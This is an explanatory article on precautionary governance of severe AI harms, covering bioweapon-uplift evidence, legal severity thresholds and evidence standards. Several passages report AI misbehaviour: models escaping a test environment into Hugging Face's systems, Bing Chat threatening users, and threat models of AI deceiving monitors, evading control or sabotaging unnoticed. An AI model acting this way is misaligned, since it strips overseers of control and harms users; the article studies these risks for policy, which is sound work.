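# Precautionary governance of severe AI harms and the periodic reassessment of precautions

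## What it means to act before the evidence is complete

Precautionary governance means restricting a technology, or attaching conditions to its use, before anyone can show how likely it is to do serious damage. The rules that justify such restrictions are called the precautionary principle, though lawyers and philosophers have written many versions, which differ over how bad the feared harm must be and how much evidence is needed to act. The idea developed in environmental and health policy from the 1970s onward. Governments and AI companies now face the same kind of decision, usually with less time to make it.

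Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had to act on incomplete evidence in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4, a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time). Its staff could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. The company's policy sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that require stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that these safeguards apply both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had not determined this for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. They included real-time filters on requests and answers, which block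 a narrow class of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The company kept the option of loosening the safeguards if later tests put the model below the threshold.

OpenAI made much the same choice two months later. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, it conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the new product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied its safeguards for "High" capability. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), could not say for sure that the danger was real but thought releasing the product without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

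### Why the companies did not wait for the studies

The evidence in these decisions comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do or help a person do. In automated tests, the model answers virology questions or works through a design task. In red teaming, experts play the attacker and rate the help they get. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

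Anthropic had some evidence when it acted. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates human studies, including a controlled trial that found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. But the same table includes an eight-person laboratory study from 2025 that found no evidence of uplift, and a ten-person one whose results favoured the group with AI but which was too small to be conclusive.

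A much larger laboratory trial began about a month after the release of Opus 4. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus. About half had the leading AI models of the day, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

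The laboratory trial's results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), published the same month, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems solved at a computer. The two findings are compatible, since answering questions about laboratory work is a different skill from doing it. The laboratory trial is closer to the actual threat, but it tested 2025 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that those models had made consequential mistakes which 2026 models no longer make. The trial's null result is therefore weak evidence that newer models would not help novices in the laboratory.

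Releases, meanwhile, run on a schedule of weeks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio's outside testers got access to the OpenAI model on October 26, 2026 and delivered their final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, twenty-two days after the testers got access, which was too short a period for an eight-week trial. Reflection instead ran a small trial on paper plans, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), to see whether its model helped novices more than a rival model did. (A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what other available systems and tools already make possible.) Reflection acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant and that its laboratory trials, meant for more capable models, were at an early stage.

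In September 2026, sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether its newer Claude Mythos 5.1 passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training, and treated the model as if it did. A second, higher threshold covers models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not crossed this higher threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what test result would have counted as crossing it.

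### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish three states of knowledge that people conflate in everyday speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the standard definitions.

Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. For example, Anthropic's filters sometimes block a harmless biology question, and a company that handles millions of requests can check a sample to forecast next month's error rate. Ordinary decision theory works well here. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

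Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has no usable probabilities for them. One example is the risk that a novice builds a biological weapon with a model's help. The outcome is easy to describe, but its probability depends on how many people would try, what materials they could get and how much the model would help them. Even the best trial so far addresses only the last of these factors, and its interval spans a factor of ten. This is more information than the textbook definition of uncertainty assumes, but not enough to calculate the expected harm.

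Ignorance is worse, because some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. Anthropic's threat models include an AI system with wide access to sensitive assets that acts against its developers' intentions and hides this, in ways that raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Evaluators can test only for the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and nobody can think of every kind.

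Precautionary principles are one proposal for how to decide when expected harm can't be calculated by multiplying probability by severity. Another is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Most precautionary principles suit uncertainty better than ignorance, because someone has to identify a threat before anyone can take precautions against it.

### The weak form and the strong form

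The precautionary principle was motivated by regulatory failures. Regulators long disregarded the dangers of asbestos because no one had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived, it was too late to prevent severe damage. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) traces the principle from the first international environmental initiatives of the 1970s, through German environmental policy, where it reached legal maturity in the 1980s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, to the Rio Declaration from the 1992 United Nations conference.

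Principle 15 of that declaration is the best-known wording, and Stirling notes that more states have accepted it than any other, including sceptical ones such as the United States. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not cite gaps in the science as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This weak form rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, so a government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the damage is not serious.

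The standard example of the strong form dates from January 1998, when SEHN convened 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (SEHN, 1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity rather than the public, so the proponent must produce the evidence and loses the decision if it does not appear. It also requires an open and democratic process that includes the people the activity may affect and weighs the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

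The usual contrast is that the Rio Declaration permits precautionary action, while the Wingspread Statement requires it. The Wingspread text also omits Rio's requirements that the harm be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. Read literally, it covers far more activities and gives far less guidance about when to stop.

The 2025 decisions illustrate the difference. Under the Rio Declaration alone, Anthropic could not have defended ordinary safeguards on the grounds that the danger was unproven, though it could have argued that stricter ones cost too much. Its written policy goes further and assigns the burden of proof as the strong form does, since a model gets the stricter safeguards until the company determines that it does not need them. But the company that wanted to release the model also wrote the threshold and judged the evidence, whereas the Wingspread participants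 had a more public process in mind.

### A rule about actions, evidence or procedure

Two people can both endorse "the precautionary principle" and mean different kinds of rule by it.

The most familiar kind of precautionary principle is a rule about what to do. A typical version, from the bioethicist David Resnik, is that decision-makers should take reasonable measures to prevent or reduce threats that are plausible and serious.

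Other philosophers read the principle as a rule about evidence. A regulator can make two mistakes, raising a false alarm about a safe product or missing a real danger. Scientists ordinarily guard harder against false alarms, because a false claim, once accepted, misleads later research. On the evidential reading, regulators should guard harder against missing a danger. Toxicologists have long done something similar when they set a dose for humans by taking a dose that is acceptable in animal experiments and dividing it, usually by 100. They act on this cautious assumption until better data arrive, without having to believe that humans are a hundred times as sensitive. Anthropic seems to do the same when it treats its models as if they had passed the threshold. Critics object that weighting evidence towards bad news will distort beliefs over time. Toxicologists can reply that acting on an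 assumption doesn't require believing it, which I think is a fairly good answer as long as nobody starts to cite the assumption as a finding.

The third reading concerns procedure: who takes part, who has to supply evidence, and which arguments are allowed. Principle 15 fits this reading rather well, because it only rules out one argument, without prescribing an action or estimating the danger.

The complaint that precaution paralyses decisions applies to rules for action, while the complaint that it is unscientific applies to rules of evidence. Some versions of precaution combine the two kinds of rule. The economist Alan Randall's formula, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, has three adjustable levels: if there is evidence stronger than level E that an activity poses a threat more serious than level T, the remedy should be more potent than level R. Randall adds that E and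 T can be lower when the remedy is likely to produce new evidence. The lower levels would therefore apply to a staged release to a few hundred monitored users, but not to a ban that also stops the research.

### The European Commission's six conditions

None of this tells an official how to draft a measure. The most influential attempt to do so is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), in which the European Union's executive set out when it would invoke the principle and how. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and carry out as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. If the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain and they decide to act, six conditions apply:

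- Proportionality: the measure fits the level of protection that the authorities have chosen.
- Non-discrimination: comparable cases get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- Consistency: the measure is similar in scope and nature to those already in place in equivalent areas where the science is complete.
- Examination of costs and benefits: officials compare action with inaction, over the short and long term, and count more than money.
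- Review: officials re-examine the measure as new scientific data come in, and amend it if necessary.
- Responsibility for evidence: the measure can assign someone the job of producing the missing data.

(The EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, lists only the first five and deals with the burden of proof separately.)

The Communication takes a position between those of Rio and Wingspread. The Commission accepted that a particular measure might place the burden of proof on a producer, but refused to make that a general rule. It counted recommendations and research projects as action, as well as binding laws. It considered a total ban sometimes the only possible response, but often a disproportionate one.

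Company policies fail to meet at least one of these conditions, non-discrimination, because it requires a regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI each applied safeguards to their own models, but neither could oblige a competitor with an equally capable model to do the same.

### From environmental law to AI

The Commission wrote about the environment and human, animal and plant health. By 2016, according to Stirling, the precautionary principle's influence had spread to innovation policy and emerging technologies. Stirling listed artificial intelligence among the fields whose direction conventional risk assessment handles badly. In Stirling's view, precaution steers innovation and need not block it.

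Precautions for frontier models came largely from the companies' own safety policies, and the law has begun to follow. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Safeguards have also become part of how companies sell their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November 2026 release of one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

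The EU AI Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems that has little to do with frontier AI. An AI system is high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as deciding on welfare benefits, and it must then meet extra duties. Because the classification depends on the system's use rather than its general ability, even a simple statistical program can be high-risk.

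## Which AI harms count as severe

Almost every technology harms someone, so a precautionary rule needs a threshold below which it does not apply. The Rio Declaration sets that threshold at "serious or irreversible damage", and Randall's formula sets it at an adjustable level T, but neither gives a unit for measuring harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". This wording treats severity and irreversibility as separate properties. In practice, people use "severe" for at least four properties of a harm, and a harm can have one without the others.

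### Number, depth, irreversibility and spread

The number of people hurt is the easiest property of a harm to write into law, and investigators can usually check it afterwards, but it doesn't show how badly each person was hurt. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly calculates that a woman owes the state two years of payments. She may lose her savings and then her home. The harm is serious but affects only one household, unless the agency repeats the error thousands of times, as some governments have.

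A cyberattack on a power grid can cause harm that is widespread but repairable, and minor for most people. A two-day blackout can affect millions, but engineers restore the supply, and most customers lose little more than the food in their freezers.

Publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, is harder to classify. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Publication by itself injures nobody, but if someone discovers a dangerous ability in the model a year later, the developer cannot recall the copies. The exposure is irreversible even if no injury follows, which is one reason precautionary thinkers value keeping options open.

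Spread describes how harm travels through a system, rather than how many people it affects. If one bank uses a faulty credit-scoring model, an applicant it wrongly rejects can try another bank. If every bank licenses the same model, the system loses that fallback, even though the number of faulty decisions may be the same.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on headcount and money. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Either must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

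- gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or does something under the same conditions that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". This marginal-risk test is stricter than the ones some companies use. Reflection compared its model with a rival model, but under California's law, the availability of the same dangerous information from a rival's model would not exclude the risk.

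New York has adopted the same definition. The original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's wording, including the figure of 50. It adds that a loss of equity value, such as a fall in a company's share price, does not count as property damage. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

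An earlier draft of California's bill also set a higher threshold, of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Both legislatures halved the number of victims and kept the billion-dollar threshold, so the number of victims looks more like a political compromise than a finding about where catastrophe begins, and 51 has no special moral significance. That is not much of a criticism, since Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

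Both laws set a lower threshold for reporting. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a frontier model. The term also covers cases where nobody is hurt but a model uses deception to undermine its developer's monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

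### Systemic risks and serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act contains two definitions relevant to severity, which apply at very different scales. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text with the July 2026 changes.

A "systemic risk" is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of negative effects on areas such as public health, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". These effects must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The definition does not set a minimum number of victims or a minimum financial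 loss.

A "serious incident" can be far smaller. It is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One unplanned hospital stay can be enough, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains when providers of high-risk systems must report. The draft's test for property is whether the damage leaves the item unfit for its purpose, and it suggests that the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The minimum damage could therefore be a few hundred euros in the EU, compared with a billion dollars in California. The European threshold determines whether a company must report something that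 has already happened, while the Californian one determines which dangers a company must plan for.

The draft is most useful on irreversibility, which the American definitions leave out. Under the draft, a disruption is irreversible if repair means rebuilding physical infrastructure or replacing specialised equipment that is not readily available, such as a substation that would take years to replace. The loss of patient files or civil registries that nobody can reliably reconstruct also qualifies. This standard is practical, since almost anything can be rebuilt with enough time and money. The two-day blackout therefore does not count as an infrastructure incident, however many people lost power, unless the attackers also wrecked hard-to-replace equipment. It could still count if a patient died when a hospital's supply failed. A provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent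 should still file an initial report within two days.

### Anthropic's plain meaning

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something much worse than it means in the American laws. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, limits the term to the gravest damage that advanced AI might do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deliberately uses this "plain meaning" instead of a statutory definition.

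The policy sets no general numerical minimum for severe harm, but for novel chemical and biological weapons, the relevant events are those with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A weapon that killed 500 people would exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe tenfold but fall far short of the policy's standard. The policy also includes some dangers that involve no immediate deaths, such as research automation fast enough to upset the global balance of power.

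### Two hard cases

Definitions built around disasters work poorly for small harms that add up to a large one, and for harms to people's rights that kill nobody and cost little money.

| Definition | Floor | Many small harms | Harm to rights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53, RAISE Act) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Left out, unless they form a "single incident" | Left out |
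| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Significant impact on the EU market | Covered, if specific to the most advanced models | Covered, on the same condition |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | One death or one serious harm to health, among others | Covered only where an individual event is serious | Covered; the draft guidance adds "on a large scale" |
| Catastrophic risk (Anthropic) | Existential threat or global destabilisation, as examples | Left out, unless they destabilise global systems | Left out, with the same exception |

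If an AI agent ran a telephone scam without supervision and stole $400 from each of three million people, the total would be $1.2 billion. Theft by an unsupervised model is on California's list, but whether the law covers this scam depends on whether three million calls are a "single incident", a phrase the law does not define. If hundreds of unrelated criminals had used the model to steal the same amount, the law would not cover it.

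Deaths spread across many places can be missed in the same way. A slightly inaccurate triage tool might cause one extra death a year in each of 500 hospitals. SB 53 would not apply, because there is no single incident and the tool has done none of the things the law lists. In Europe each death would count as a serious incident, so the low threshold could reveal the pattern, but only if someone connects a death to the software, and one extra death a year in a large hospital is easy to mistake for chance.

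The AI Act also has a category of "widespread infringement", for breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several member states. On the Commission's reading, an infringement must already qualify as a serious incident before its spread matters, so the category shortens the reporting deadline but does not lower the threshold for a serious incident, even for small harms that add up.

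The second hard case is recruitment software that rejects applicants from an ethnic minority, each of whom loses an interview. This is not a catastrophic risk under California or New York law, however many applicants are affected. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risks rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy. But the EU's draft guidance lists biased recruitment as an example of a serious incident.

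The Commission's proposed interpretation would create a gap even in the European definition. The AI Act requires harm to health or property to be "serious" but sets no such threshold for breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission proposes to add one, so that companies would report only breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. That concern is fair, but the result is odd, because a single hospital stay is reportable while the woman with the wrongful welfare debt may not appear in any report unless the debt makes her ill.

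The EU's AI Act protects individuals mainly through its list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes these as uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as CV-sorting and credit scoring. The extra duties for these uses apply regardless of the number of victims. US discrimination and fraud laws still apply too, and New York's act states that its duties add to those in other laws. A harm left out of "catastrophic risk" can still be unlawful, but the precautions written for catastrophic risks were not designed to prevent it.

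An event that does little damage can also be evidence of a severe risk. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models broke out of the test environment and into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this, but that it may not require reports of future incidents. A partial breach of one company is far less severe than 50 casualties, but it is alarming because the models evaded their developer's control, which is one of the three behaviours on California's list.

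### The ruin argument

The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four co-authors proposed a different dividing line in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They reserve the principle for ruin, meaning a loss so complete that the system never recovers. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses everything cannot place another bet, however good the odds.

The argument rests on the fact that a small risk of ruin, repeated often enough, makes ruin nearly certain. Suppose that each exposure to a danger carries an independent probability *p* of ruin. The chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration, let *p* be one in a thousand per major AI release, and let the industry make 20 such releases a year. The chance of ruin is then about 2% after one year, 18% after ten years, 63% after fifty and over 99% after 250.

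Ordinary losses, unlike ruin, can be spread over many releases. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion costs $1 million per release on average, so an insurer can collect premiums on a thousand releases to pay for the one that goes wrong. After ruin there are no further releases over which to spread the loss. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that cost-benefit analysis works well enough for local harms but fails for harms that are both irreversible and able to spread through the whole system. They therefore left small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk analysis, since an accident would stay local, but applied the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops. Many scientists rejected that application, which shows that the principle's reach depends heavily on what is judged capable of causing ruin.

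The calculation also assumes that *p* stays constant. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 2% and better safeguards halve it every year, the total chance over all future years never exceeds 4%. Refusing the exposure and making each exposure safer fast enough are therefore both ways to avoid near-certain ruin.

Very few AI harms amount to ruin. Neither fifty deaths nor a billion dollars of damage does. Societies recover from blackouts, and they survived COVID-19, the yardstick in Anthropic's policy, though it killed millions of people. For most of the harms that the laws describe, the ruin argument gives no reason to set aside ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Losing a home is ruin for the family, but Taleb and his co-authors are concerned with the survival of the whole system, which one household's loss does not threaten.

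A better reply is to concede most of the objection and point to acts that fall short of ruin but make it more likely. Anthropic's policy gives the example of sabotage by an AI system that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". According to the policy, irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage, presumably because people can repair what they find. Such sabotage might at first hurt nobody and break nothing of value, so it would fall below every numerical floor above, but it would increase *p* for every later exposure. Publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model would have a similar effect, since each copy is a further exposure that the developer can no longer make safer.

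## How much evidence justifies acting

A precautionary rule needs an evidence threshold as well as a minimum severity, because people can describe terrible harms they have no reason to expect. The threshold is the least evidence of a threat that justifies a precautionary measure. If officials set it too low, they will restrict harmless systems (false alarms, or type I errors), and if they set it too high, they will permit harmful ones (missed dangers, or type II errors). With the same evidence, they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

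### What each error costs

The right threshold depends on the cost of each error. Let *q* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do if nobody restricted it, and *C* the cost of restricting a system that turns out to be harmless. If the restriction works perfectly, permitting the system has an expected loss of *qH*, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*C*. Restricting is the better choice when *qH* is larger than (1 − *q*)*C*, which is the same as

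*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose missing the danger would do 99 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a release. Delay is then justified if the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If a filter gave the same protection and using it needlessly did a hundredth as much harm as a needless delay, the threshold for the filter would be about 0.01%. Requiring danger to be more likely than not, as in an ordinary civil lawsuit, makes sense only if the two errors are equally harmful.

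Nobody has a reliable *q* for the severe harms of AI, so the formula can't settle a real case. It can still rank cases, since less evidence should be needed when the measure is less burdensome or the harm is worse. But as *H* grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, which leads to the absurd conclusion that any claim about the end of the world, however weak the evidence for it, justifies any restriction.

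The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a precautionary rule must be consistent, meaning that it must not forbid the precaution it recommends, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. If an imaginable catastrophe were enough to justify blocking an AI model, it would also be enough to forbid blocking it, since one can imagine that the model would have designed the vaccine for the next pandemic. Steel first fixes the harm that the rule should prevent, then chooses the least demanding evidence requirement under which the rule does not contradict itself. This puts the threshold above bare possibility but doesn't determine how far above.

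### Between conjecture and proof

The leading European Union court case on how much evidence justifies precaution concerns an antibiotic in animal feed. Pfizer made virginiamycin, which farmers gave to livestock to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to humans. In 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew the additive's authorisation, although the EU's scientific committee had advised that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer sued. According to a case summary from the United Nations Environment Programme, the company argued that the EU institutions had made errors in assessing the risk and had misapplied the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance rejected all its claims in September 2002.

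*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes the court's two-part test. The authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real or that its effects would be serious, but they may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified.

Judges require more than conjecture but less than proof before authorities can act under the precautionary principle. If they demanded proof, the principle would never apply, because ordinary safety law can deal with a proven danger. But if conjecture were enough, authorities could ban anything, because no producer can prove the absence of every possible risk.

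A duty to investigate lies between the two. Before invoking the principle, the authorities must carry out a risk assessment, which estimates the probability and severity of the harmful effect. The data available at the time must adequately support the concern, even if scientists still disagree about it. The Council could depart from its committee's advice, but only by giving scientific reasons of its own.

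The Pfizer test binds public authorities in the EU, and no AI company has to meet it. If it were applied to AI, the fear that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon would count as more than conjecture, because it has a known mechanism and a body of test results behind it. A warning that some future model might do something terrible would fail if it came with no account of how and no relevant test. The Pfizer test is much less help in deciding how strong the results must be, which is what most of the argument over AI is about.

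### The veto of SB 1047

The American argument peaked over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they controlled and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

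In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. But he insisted that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". These positions are compatible if forecasts count as evidence, and Newsom seems to have thought they do, because he objected to the lack of an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

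Newsom's more specific complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and training cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. This worry is reasonable, but it is also a prediction about harms that nobody had observed. He gave no data for it in his message, even though he thought the bill itself was too speculative.

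Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the veto in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that the bill mainly required developers who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol of their own choosing. He found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's own call for safety protocols in his message. If Mowshowitz's description is right, the cost *C* was small, and the bill could be justified with less evidence than Newsom demanded. The liability provisions make the cost harder to judge, since a developer can't know in advance how much liability it will face.

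### The case for strong evidence first

Five days before the veto, 17 academics had published a more careful version of the governor's position. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Other writers have supplied further premises, and the combined argument runs as follows:

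1. Costly rules that rest on a wrong picture of the risk do lasting damage.
2. The evidence about severe AI harms is too thin to give a reliable picture.
3. The evidence that matters is about marginal risk, and little of the existing evidence measures that.
4. Lawmakers should therefore hold costly rules to a high standard of evidence, and study the risks in the meantime.

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), written by a British chartered engineer under a pen name, gives the fullest defence of the first premise. It describes a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions, which then prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Engineers also build a rule's assumptions into their systems, so repealing the rule can be much easier than undoing its technical effects. And established companies may welcome rules that make it harder for newcomers to raise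 money.

These drawbacks are real but vary a great deal from one rule to another. A ban on training large models would stop experiments, but a duty to publish test results would not and might lead to more. The first premise therefore supports a high threshold for bans but not for rules in general, which is why Bommasani and colleagues limited their claim to "highly committal" policy.

For the second premise, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (one of the 17 academics) and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They conclude that policymakers should not act on such estimates, and they reject the precautionary principle. The point about calibration is sound, but it applies equally to low estimates, so it does not support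 the view that the danger is too improbable to act on. It does undermine restrictions justified only by a probability estimate.

The third premise is the easiest to turn into an impossible demand. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to leave the existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with earlier computer systems. It is sensible to measure those risks for an existing model, but for the next model they have to be forecast. Any such forecast is partly speculative, so a government that waited for a full understanding would always be regulating the previous generation of models.

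### Evidence as a biased sample

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the main reply to the 17 academics, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenge the academics' second premise. They agree that the evidence is thin but argue that the processes that produce it tend to hide certain harms, so a rule of acting only on existing evidence will systematically neglect those harms.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so other developers could not learn from it.

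Researchers also study what they can measure. A developer can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate the group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect. Standard tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly tracked how capable the systems were.

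Unprecedented disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount safety warnings. The mistake was to treat nine good flights as if they outweighed the warnings, which were also evidence. The example therefore doesn't support a general case for acting without evidence.

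The last source of bias is money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, and most computer science professors have worked for or received funding from large technology companies. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's strategy of delay. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also complain that the 17 academics' paper did not disclose five of its authors' company ties, though a later version lists several such roles. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to be suspicious of an argument, but they do not make its premises false.

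A biased record can also overstate danger as well as understate it. prof serious suspects that some of the public worry about AI is a "performance of concern", and a company may gain from advertising how powerful its product is. Casper and colleagues give good reasons to think that the record omits harms, but no way to estimate how many. Treating a missing study as if it had found a danger would be a mistake.

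### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues do not need that inference, because they propose rules that would supply the missing studies. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that process rules are more useful the less anyone knows.

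They list 15 measures of this kind. Among other things, developers would register their frontier models with the government, assess the risks, let an independent body do the same, monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. Courts could compare one developer's safety documents with another's. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and the United States had fully adopted one.

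The emphasis on documents is meant to give companies a reason to find out what their products do. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent can use a document such as an engineer's honest email in court. A legal duty to keep records changes this incentive by making it a legal risk to have no records.

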